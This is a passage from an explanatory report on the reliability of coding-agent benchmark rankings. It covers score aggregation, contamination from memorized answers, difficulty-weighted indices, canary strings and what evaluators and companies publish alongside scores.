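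Even the way a benchmark combines results affects the ranking. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that measures how much faster a model makes a program. The benchmark combines the speedups with a harmonic mean, which gives very low values great weight. If a model doubled the speed of nine programs and got the minimum value of 0.001 on a tenth, its ordinary average would be 1.8, but its harmonic mean would be about 0.01. In the paper, limiting how much any one task could lower the overall score changed six of eight ranks.

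### Large gaps on old benchmarks

Small gaps on SWE-bench Verified are weak evidence of which model is better, but large ones can be informative. Liu and colleagues compared all 435 pairs of entries in the top 30 and found 194 significant differences, whereas chance alone would produce only about 22 if all the entries were equally good. On the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 problems and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighboring pairs differed significantly.

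Contamination is also less likely to explain a large gap by itself. Suppose two equally able models would each solve 80% of a test without memorized answers. One gains a 0.8-point lead if it has memorized answers to 4% of the problems it would otherwise fail. If both would solve 60%, one would need to have memorized answers to 75% of the problems it would otherwise fail in order to score 90%. Researchers have produced effects that large by deliberately training models on a test, but accidental contamination would have to be extensive to have the same effect.

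Large gaps are meaningful only if the harnesses are comparable. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 SWE-bench Verified problems across nine harnesses, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. The size of a gap may also change on new problems, since Kimi K2 Thinking was much closer to Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-rebench's fresh issues than on SWE-bench Verified.

A nearly solved benchmark is still useful for testing cheaper models and catching mistakes in new versions. If a developer's new model fails a task that every recent model solves, the developer has good reason to investigate.

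### Averages and difficulty-weighted indices

Averaging several benchmarks reduces chance errors, but it doesn't remove an error that they share. Suppose model A solves 70% of the problems in each of four benchmarks. Model B would solve 60%, but it has memorized enough answers to add ten points to each score. Both models then average 70%, and adding more benchmarks with the same fault would make that wrong result more precise without correcting it.

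Including saturated benchmarks in an average makes a real difference between models look smaller. If model A leads model B by one point on three easy tests and by 20 points on a hard one, its average lead is less than six points. Red Hat's *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3* uses a Bradley–Terry model instead of averaging raw scores. It ranks models by estimating the strengths that best fit the results of their head-to-head comparisons. This method can handle missing results, but it counts a win from memorized answers as much as any other win.

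Another kind of index uses the difficulty of each problem. It extends the logistic formula with a number a for how sharply the problem separates weaker models from stronger ones:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

As before, P is the chance of success, θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which problems. The information a problem provides about a model's ability is proportional to a²P(1 − P), where a measures how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones. If two problems have the same a, one that the model has a 50% chance of solving is about 25 times as informative as one it has a 99% chance of solving.

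Difficulty weighting has little effect on a single benchmark. If every problem has the same a and all models take the same problems, it ranks the models in the same order as their total scores. When Liu and colleagues let a vary, the estimated abilities still had a 0.971 correlation with the ordinary scores. Difficulty weighting is more useful when models have taken different tests, because it can adjust for how hard each test was.

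Weighting also can't add information that the problems lack. In the same analysis, SWE-bench Verified provided 2.3 times as much information about a typical entry as about one in the top ten. Dropping problems that were no longer informative widened the spread of the top 30 scores from 8.8 points to 18.7, but none of the 29 pairs of neighboring entries became significantly different. A paired comparison already ignores problems on which two models get the same result.

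Contamination can also look like ability in an index. If one weak model memorizes a hard problem, the model's estimated ability rises, but if most models memorize it, the problem appears easy.

### What should be published with a score?

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail would record how people checked the benchmark, which tasks they removed, what unstated details the tests require, how the makers limited leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should show a score for that part next to the headline score.

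Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal tests. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark. It gave no scores for rival models and did not say what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

A second score that excludes faulty tasks can mislead if a company chooses which tasks to exclude after seeing its results. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues warn that developers could use lists of faulty tasks to inflate their scores. An independent group could prevent this by finalizing the list before anyone runs the models. Publishing the scores with and without the excluded tasks would show how much the exclusions matter.

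Checking benchmark tasks carefully takes a lot of time. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 minutes of expert time to check each multiple-choice question on machine learning or finance. They kept only hard questions because easy and medium ones barely separated the models in early trials.

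AI can reduce the cost of a first check of benchmark tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of an automated audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks at less than $15. But people still need to review the findings. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues checked 56 major faults that their system had reported from the task files alone, and 73% fully matched the reviewers' judgment.

Canary strings, long random codes that a benchmark's makers put in every file, are an easy way to reduce contamination. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has probably trained on the files. The method depends on developers running the search, and it misses copies without the code, reworded problems and solutions that were already public. For example, if SWE-bench's files had a canary, filtering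 for it would not remove the original fixes in Django's own code.

Publishing the result for each problem makes paired comparisons possible. Liu and colleagues could run paired comparisons because SWE-bench's maintainers publish these results for every entry, but only 61 of the 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified named a single model in a usable form. A Stanford database of benchmark results has outcomes for 6,271 SWE-rebench tasks, but from only one model, so it can't be used to compare models on that benchmark.

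Companies that worry about exposing secret tests and speeding up contamination can still publish the data for a paired comparison, which requires only a table of passes and failures with anonymous task numbers. Publishing the tasks and solutions does carry that risk, and Vrdoljak and colleagues compromised by releasing 24 tasks with their graders and results and keeping 76 private. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, and if a later model does much better on them than on the private ones, contamination is a likely reason. But with only 24 public tasks, a model whose results vary as much as Claude Opus 5.5's would have to score about 11 points higher on them before the difference could be distinguished from chance.
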